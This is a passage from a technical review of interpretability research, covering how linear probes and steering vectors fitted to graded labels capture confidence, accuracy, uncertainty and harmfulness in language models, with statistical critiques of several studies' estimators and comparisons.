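A correlation of 0.94 would look like success on ordinary held-out data. With graded labels, the researcher can build a harder test by selecting prompts from a large pool until length and score are uncorrelated, then selecting again for a negative correlation. The test set can be much smaller than the training set, so discarding prompts matters less here than in matching. For a steering vector, the researcher should also record the length and topic of the steered outputs, since a judge who favors long answers would give higher scores to a vector that only made them longer.

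## Confidence, entropy and harmfulness as graded targets

Confidence, uncertainty and harmfulness can each refer to several measurable quantities. A model's confidence can mean the numerical confidence in its written output, the probability it assigns to its answer, or how often its answers are right. A direction fitted to one of these labels may not resemble a direction fitted to another, and researchers have mostly used different estimators for each.

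### Accuracy and stated confidence in the same model

Miao and Ungar fitted ridge regressions to two graded labels in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. The first label was empirical accuracy, the share of correct answers among 50 sampled for each question. For this label they recorded activations at the end of a prompt that asked only for an answer. The second was stated confidence, taken from a prompt that asked the model to rate its chance of solving the problem, but not to solve it.

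In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's readings at layer 21 correlated at 0.80 with binned accuracy. The activations therefore contain a graded estimate of success before the model starts its answer. On test questions, R² reached 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence.

The two weight vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer, which is close to chance, since two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains good information about its accuracy but doesn't use it to produce its stated confidence.

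Nearly orthogonal weight vectors are weak evidence for this by themselves. Sampling noise pulls the cosine between any two estimates toward zero, and orthogonal filters can still have correlated readings. For example, if two activation coordinates have a correlation of 0.8, so do the readings of the orthogonal filters (1, 0) and (0, 1).

To address the problem of correlated readings, Miao and Ungar also reduced the activations to 200 principal components and found ten predictive directions each for accuracy and confidence. With the top five directions for each label, the highest correlation between any combination of accuracy readings and any combination of confidence readings was 0.40 at one layer and between 0.23 and 0.36 at most others. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its R², while removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe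 with 72–96%. The two labels overlap a little, but a probe for one is a poor substitute for a probe for the other.

Unlike the regression filters, the differences of means for confidence and accuracy were not orthogonal at some layers. Miao and Ungar subtracted the mean activation of low-confidence examples from that of high-confidence examples, and did the same for accuracy. With a prompt that asked only for a rating, the cosine between the two vectors rose to 0.26 at layer 21. With a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell to −0.63 at layer 15. A shared influence such as question difficulty can align two mean differences even when the regression filters are orthogonal.

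Miao and Ungar call the negative cosine "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging one's chances of success. But their combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations at the prompt's last token, before the model had written any reasoning. The change must therefore come from the prompt's wording or computation that prepares for the solution.

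### Steering stated confidence toward accuracy

For steering, Miao and Ungar used only a mean difference. They asked each question with 11 framings, most of which added a note, such as one telling the model to keep its confidence below 20 on most problems. For each question, they took the average activation over the framings that produced high confidence and subtracted the average over those that produced low confidence. They then averaged these differences over questions.

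This method controls for topic and difficulty. The high and low ratings of a question come from different framings, so the vector may partly represent an instruction to be cautious, although Miao and Ungar write that the method also controls for framing.

The vector strongly affects the confidence that the models state. On competition mathematics, changing the steering strength from −0.75 to 0.75 raised Llama's average confidence from 18 to 86, Mistral's from 23 to 99 and Qwen's from 29 to 93. Vectors built from mathematics questions also shifted confidence on three other datasets, although on one Qwen's average rose only from 58 to 69.

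To improve calibration, Miao and Ungar combined the regression with the mean difference. The accuracy probe predicts the model's success rate on a question, and a monotone correction fitted to validation questions adjusts the prediction. A second curve gives the average confidence the model states at each steering strength. They inverted this curve to find the strength at which the model should state the predicted success rate.

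The table shows expected calibration error on the mathematics questions, in percentage points. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among questions with similar confidence.

| Model | Unsteered confidence | Steered confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

The error fell by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6, but the regression supplies the right number for each question, and the mean difference only gets the model to state it. Miao and Ungar compared steered confidence with unsteered confidence, token probabilities and a prompting method. They didn't compare it with the probe's corrected prediction, which a system could display directly.

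Calibration error also doesn't measure whether a model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A model that stated its overall accuracy on every question would have an error of zero. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) steered ten components that inflate stated confidence in Llama-3.2-3B. Calibration error on factual questions fell from 0.570 to 0.063 at a strength of 0.5 and to 0.020 at 0.6. But the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, was better at 0.5 (0.146) than at 0.6 (0.161). This suggests that the stronger setting improved calibration but made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

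To find these components, Zhao and colleagues needed a label with a gradient. A number in sampled text doesn't have one, so they used the average logit of six high ratings minus the average logit of six low ones. Changes in this label correlated with changes in the stated number at 0.82 in one model and 0.73 in the other. Like the log-probability margin, this label has an exact direction in the final normalized activation, which a researcher can compute from the output weights without fitting anything.

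### Confidence and commitment

Stated confidence may measure a model's readiness to act on an answer more than the answer's chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models answered questions and rated their confidence, and later chose whether to give each answer to a user or abstain. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

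The study also used the model's calibrated probability for its chosen answer as a label, which predicted abstention and correctness about equally well. In models that answered without reasoning, the study then removed the part of the ten-step confidence ratings that answer probability predicts. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

Activations from Gemma 4 31B show a similar split. A logistic probe on layer 38 activations taken immediately after the model's answer predicted the later decision to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while correctness probes reached at most about 0.66 at any layer. The two probes' weight vectors at layer 38 had a cosine similarity of −0.01.

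Readings along the decision direction formed two clusters, and the smaller one contained 15.7% of the trials, close to the abstention rate of 15.3%. If the clusters also appear in trials that the probe wasn't trained on, the model's internal state is nearly a yes-or-no decision. This would be the step-function case described earlier, in which dividing the trials into two groups can work better than using graded scores.

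For steering, the study built one vector from stated confidence and another from answer probability, each from the top and bottom 100 trials. Their cosine similarity was 0.35 to 0.48 in layers 31 to 40. The study then projected the answer-probability direction out of the confidence vector, leaving the part specific to stated confidence, which had 77–88% of the original squared length. Steering along this part toward low confidence raised abstention on 200 held-out trials. Steering toward high confidence lowered abstention less, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. The part specific to answer probability also changed abstention, so both quantities appear to influence the decision to abstain.

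Each remainder is perpendicular to the other label's mean difference, but a probe for that label reads the activations along a filter, which usually points in a different direction from the mean difference. Adding the confidence remainder could therefore still change the answer probability read from the model's activations. Measuring the readings for both confidence and answer probability during steering would show how specific the effect is.

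In Gemma 3 27B, the original vectors for stated confidence and answer probability had a cosine of about 0.80, so projecting one out of the other would leave only about 36% of the squared length. The overlap between the two directions therefore depends on the model. The study didn't steer with the separate parts in Gemma 3 27B.

### Why commitment vectors barely change stated confidence

*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied confidence during long reasoning in three 32-billion-parameter models. The models proposed 6 to 10 answers per solution on average, although 84–89% of solutions contained only one distinct answer. After each proposal, the researchers appended a request for a confidence rating from 0 to 9. Their continuous label was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability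 the model assigned to each.

They split these scores at the median and subtracted the mean activation of 100 low-confidence proposals from that of 100 high-confidence ones. They also built a commitment vector by comparing final proposals with earlier ones that the model later reconsidered. Near the layers where the confidence vector most affected backtracking, the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.028.

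The table shows the difference between the effects of positive and negative steering. "Backtracking" is the probability that a word such as "Wait" or "But" comes immediately after a proposal.

| Model | Backtracking, confidence vector | Backtracking, commitment vector | Stated confidence, confidence vector | Stated confidence, commitment vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
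| Qwen 3 32B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence vector controlled backtracking about as well as the vector built from backtracking itself, but the commitment vector had little effect on stated confidence. This may be because the commitment vector acts close to the output. When Cheng and colleagues mapped it onto the vocabulary, its negative side promoted words such as "However" and "But". Token position may also contribute. The confidence vector came from the last token of the confidence question, where the researchers tested its effect on ratings, while the commitment vector came from the end of the answer proposal.

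The limits of the rating scale make the two vectors harder to compare. The confidence vector lowered ratings by 3.3 to 5.2 points but raised them by only 0.9 to 1.2, because a proposal that starts at 8 can rise by just one point. The commitment vector therefore seems relatively strong in the upward direction, where it had 31–59% of the confidence vector's effect, compared with 6–19% downward. In the third of proposals with the lowest initial ratings, the confidence vector raised ratings by 1.9 to 2.5 points, while the commitment vector had a much weaker but nonzero effect of 0.4 to 1.2 points.

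A ceiling like this can distort any comparison of steering vectors that uses bounded ratings. Comparing examples with similar initial ratings or measuring the effect in logits, as Zhao and colleagues do, reduces the problem.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the confidence vector merely represents position in the solution, since confidence tends to rise as a solution progresses. On a scale from 0 for the first proposal to 1 for the last, the high-confidence group was on average 0.27 later than the low-confidence group. Matching the groups on position reduced this gap to 0.05, and the vector computed from the matched groups kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking. It kept almost all of the effect on stated confidence in two models but only 64% in Qwen, so position may account for part of the original Qwen result.

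Adding a small multiple of the vector throughout generation also shortened whole responses by 8–20% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4–2.3 percentage points.

### Entropy and answer probability

Answer probability has the same symmetry as entropy in the earlier toy model, since a model can be equally sure whether it picks option A or option B. Averaging over confident answers should therefore cancel any direction representing a preference for one option. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* ensures this by balancing the groups across the four answer positions. A vector still remained, and its specific part changed abstention. Gemma 4 apparently represents the strength of its preference separately from which option it prefers, which the toy model doesn't allow for. Averaging can find such a direction even when the entropy is symmetric in the logits.

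Entropy may still be a poor stand-in for confidence in an answer. Cheng and colleagues found no significant relationship between the entropy of a proposal sentence and whether the proposal was final. This fits the earlier observation that token entropy is high wherever a sentence could continue in several ways.

Entropy is more informative when averaged over a whole solution. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for predicting wrong answers in three reasoning models on four benchmarks. Average entropy had an AUROC of 67.3%, slightly below the 68.6% for the number of generated tokens. Among outputs of similar length, the AUROC fell to 52.4% for token count but only to 65.8% for entropy.

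Their comparison included one direction learned from labels, which contrasts honest and dishonest representations. Its AUROC fell from 68.8% to 63.3% under the same control for length, so part of its advantage came from length. These results concern prediction, and Braun and colleagues used entropy directly as a signal, without fitting a direction to it.

### Whether uncertainty is one direction

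In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained a separate logistic probe for each of 16 question-answering datasets to predict whether the model's answer would be right. At the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' accuracy on new questions from the same dataset ranged from 58% to 76%.

The weight vectors from different datasets were nearly orthogonal, and most probes performed close to chance on other datasets. The exceptions included three sets of mathematical word problems, where probes transferred well. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models represent several distinct kinds of uncertainty.

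The low cosines don't establish this, because two estimates of the same direction can also have a low cosine. In the earlier example with 400 examples and 4,096 equally variable dimensions, a ridge estimate had a cosine of at most about 0.31 with the true direction. Two independent estimates of it would then have a cosine of only about 0.1 with each other, the square of 0.31. Training two probes on separate halves of one dataset would show how low the cosine can be when the underlying direction is the same.

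The failure to transfer is better evidence, but it may have a technical cause. Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy, which depends on each probe's threshold. If activations from a new dataset are all shifted to one side of the threshold, the probe classifies every question the same way, even if it ranks the questions correctly. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it would distinguish a wrong direction from a wrong threshold.

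By contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that confidence vectors from five datasets had cosines of at least 0.85 with one another within each model. The datasets included competition mathematics and general-knowledge questions. If the remaining differences were independent noise, each vector would have a cosine of about 0.92 or more with a common direction.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Cheng and colleagues averaged activations, used stated confidence as the label, and always took the activation after the same sentence. Cohen and colleagues fitted classifiers to correctness, and a model may be wrong for different reasons on different datasets, such as a missing fact on a trivia question or an arithmetic slip on a mathematics problem. These classifiers also transferred better between datasets in instruction-tuned models, so training may make the representation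 more uniform.

Braun and colleagues define kinds of uncertainty in advance instead of looking for them in labeled answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect words that express uncertainty or certainty and sort them into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.
2. For each word, compute the direction in activation space that most raises the word's logit, using derivatives averaged over many contexts.
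3. In each category, average the directions for the uncertainty words and subtract the average for the certainty words.
4. Adjust the four resulting vectors so that they are orthogonal.

This requires no graded label. It also avoids the cancellation that affects entropy, because the logit of a word such as "unclear" has no symmetry around zero. But the last step makes the vectors orthogonal, so their orthogonality is not a finding about the model. If two of the original vectors had a cosine of 0.9, they would be 26 degrees apart, and making only that pair orthogonal would turn each vector by 32 degrees. The cosines before this step would be more informative about whether the categories are distinct.

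Some independent evidence supports the categories. Braun and colleagues compared prompts that create each kind of uncertainty without naming it. When they translated the activation differences into vocabulary, incompleteness gave words such as "cannot" and "unable", while conflicting evidence gave "controversial" and "contentious". They also steered with each of the four directions separately and give examples of hesitant responses to simple questions.

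Combining the four readings with average entropy gave the best predictions of wrong answers. Among outputs of similar length, the combination had an AUROC of 68–71%, compared with 63–69% for entropy alone. The word-based directions therefore add information that entropy lacks. A comparison with a single direction for general uncertainty would show whether all four are needed.

These results make it unlikely that a single direction represents every kind of uncertainty. Accuracy, stated confidence and answer probability can have different directions within one model. However, one vector can work well across very different subjects for a single label and a fixed question format.

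### What harmfulness scores measure

StrongREJECT scores the model's response, not the request. In a model that usually refuses dangerous requests, the most harmful requests can receive the lowest scores. A direction fitted to predict these scores from activations at the last token of the prompt would then mostly represent whether the model is about to comply, and might even point away from harmful requests. To estimate a direction for the harmfulness of requests, a researcher needs a judge that rates the requests.

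Agreement between judges limits how much a graded score can add. If two judges measure the same quantity with independent errors of equal size, the correlation between their scores equals the reliability of each. Ma, Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 in *HarmProfile*. Under these assumptions, 1,000 scored prompts would estimate the covariance direction about as well as 410 perfectly scored ones.

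Both assumptions are questionable. StrongREJECT scores and head-to-head comparisons may measure somewhat different things, in which case 0.41 understates the reliability of each. The judges may also share errors, such as a preference for confident writing. Shared errors act as confounders and make the correlation overstate the judges' reliability.

Percentages of agreement are hard to compare with correlations. For two normally distributed scores with correlation r, both split at the median, the share of examples on which they agree is

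1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

By a rough conversion, a correlation of 0.41 gives 63% agreement, and the 78–87% agreement between model and human verdicts in the counseling benchmark *MHSafeEval* would correspond to correlations of 0.77 to 0.92. This suggests that judges can be much more reliable on one well-defined type of harm than on harmful responses in general. The conversion also implies that high agreement on two classes doesn't make the two-class label better than the underlying scores.

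### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) divided harmfulness into 55 subconcepts, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. For each, they trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish 10 harmful prompts from 10 ordinary instructions. They then applied a singular value decomposition to the 55 weight vectors to find the directions that account for most of the vectors' combined squared length.

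Shah and colleagues found that one direction accounted for at least 95% of the harmfulness subspace in every layer except the second to last, and they conclude that the subspace is close to a single line. Steering along this direction nearly eliminated harmful responses on a jailbreak benchmark, with a small loss of general accuracy.

The choice of comparison group may explain much of this. All the probes contrast harmful questions with general instructions, so every weight vector can include the difference in style between the two datasets. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared component and a component specific to its subconcept, with the specific components pointing in unrelated directions. The shared component then accounts for 95% of the squared length if it is about 4.4 times as long as a typical specific component. Subtracting the average of the 55 vectors before the decomposition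 would show how much structure remains among the kinds of harm.

The probes' average accuracy also fell from 90% on the test split to 65% on unfamiliar data, which consisted of a different set of harmful prompts and a set of mathematics problems. A good harmfulness detector should separate these two groups easily because their subjects are so different. The 90% figure is weak evidence because each probe had only 20 prompts, so a 10% test split contains either two prompts or individual tokens from prompts that the probe has already seen. Some of the highest-scoring words, such as "say", "top" and "stopped", have no clear connection to harm.

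A single direction didn't contain all the information about harm either. After Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations, new probes were still highly accurate. Removing all 55 directions raised the share of safe responses only from 89% to 91%, and removing the dominant direction alone had the same effect.

Hiramatsu and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion, since their contrast of severity 3 with severity 0 separated into vectors for cyberattacks, explosives and other harms. Both results are possible if activations contain one component that all harmful texts share and other components specific to particular types of harm. Comparing every type with the same harmless texts emphasizes the shared component, and looking for differences among harmful texts reveals the specific ones.

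Neither study regresses activations on severity. Such a regression would have to control for the type of harm, because types differ in average severity. Suppose two types are equally common, with average severities of 0.3 and 0.7 and a variance of 0.04 within each type. If v is the severity vector and D is the difference between the two types' activations at equal severity, the covariance direction points along v + 1.25D. If v and D are orthogonal and equally long, this direction has a cosine of only 0.62 with v and depends more on the type of harm than on severity. Subtracting each type's average activation first would remove D, but this requires several grades of severity within each type, which a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts doesn't have.

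### Which estimators the studies compared

The table shows how each study computed its directions and whether it tested another estimator. It omits the study by Zhao and colleagues because they steered individual components instead of a concept direction.

| Study | Label | Estimator | Comparison with another estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | Accuracy and stated confidence, both graded | Ridge for reading, mean difference for steering | Only of the angle between the two concepts |
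| *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* | Stated confidence and answer probability, both graded | Mean difference between the top and bottom 100 | None |
| Cheng and colleagues | Average rating from 0 to 9 | Mean difference after a median split | None |
| Cohen and colleagues | Right or wrong | Logistic regression | None |
| Braun and colleagues | None; uses words for uncertainty | Averaged gradients | With a supervised direction, for predicting errors |
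| Shah and colleagues | Harmful or harmless | Linear classifier | None |

None of these studies steered with both a regression direction and a two-group direction fitted to the same graded label, so their results can't show whether keeping the full scores would have produced better vectors.

Cheng and colleagues' data would suit such a test because their label is already continuous. For Olmo 3 32B on grade-school mathematics, the training split contained about 3,100 rated proposals, of which they used 200. If the ratings were normally distributed and the proposals independent, the covariance direction computed from all 3,100 would use about 24 times as much information as a median split of 200. The real gain would be smaller because proposals from the same solution resemble one another and many ratings are near the top of the scale. A fair test would also include a mean difference computed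 from all 3,100 proposals, to separate the benefit of graded labels from the benefit of a larger sample.
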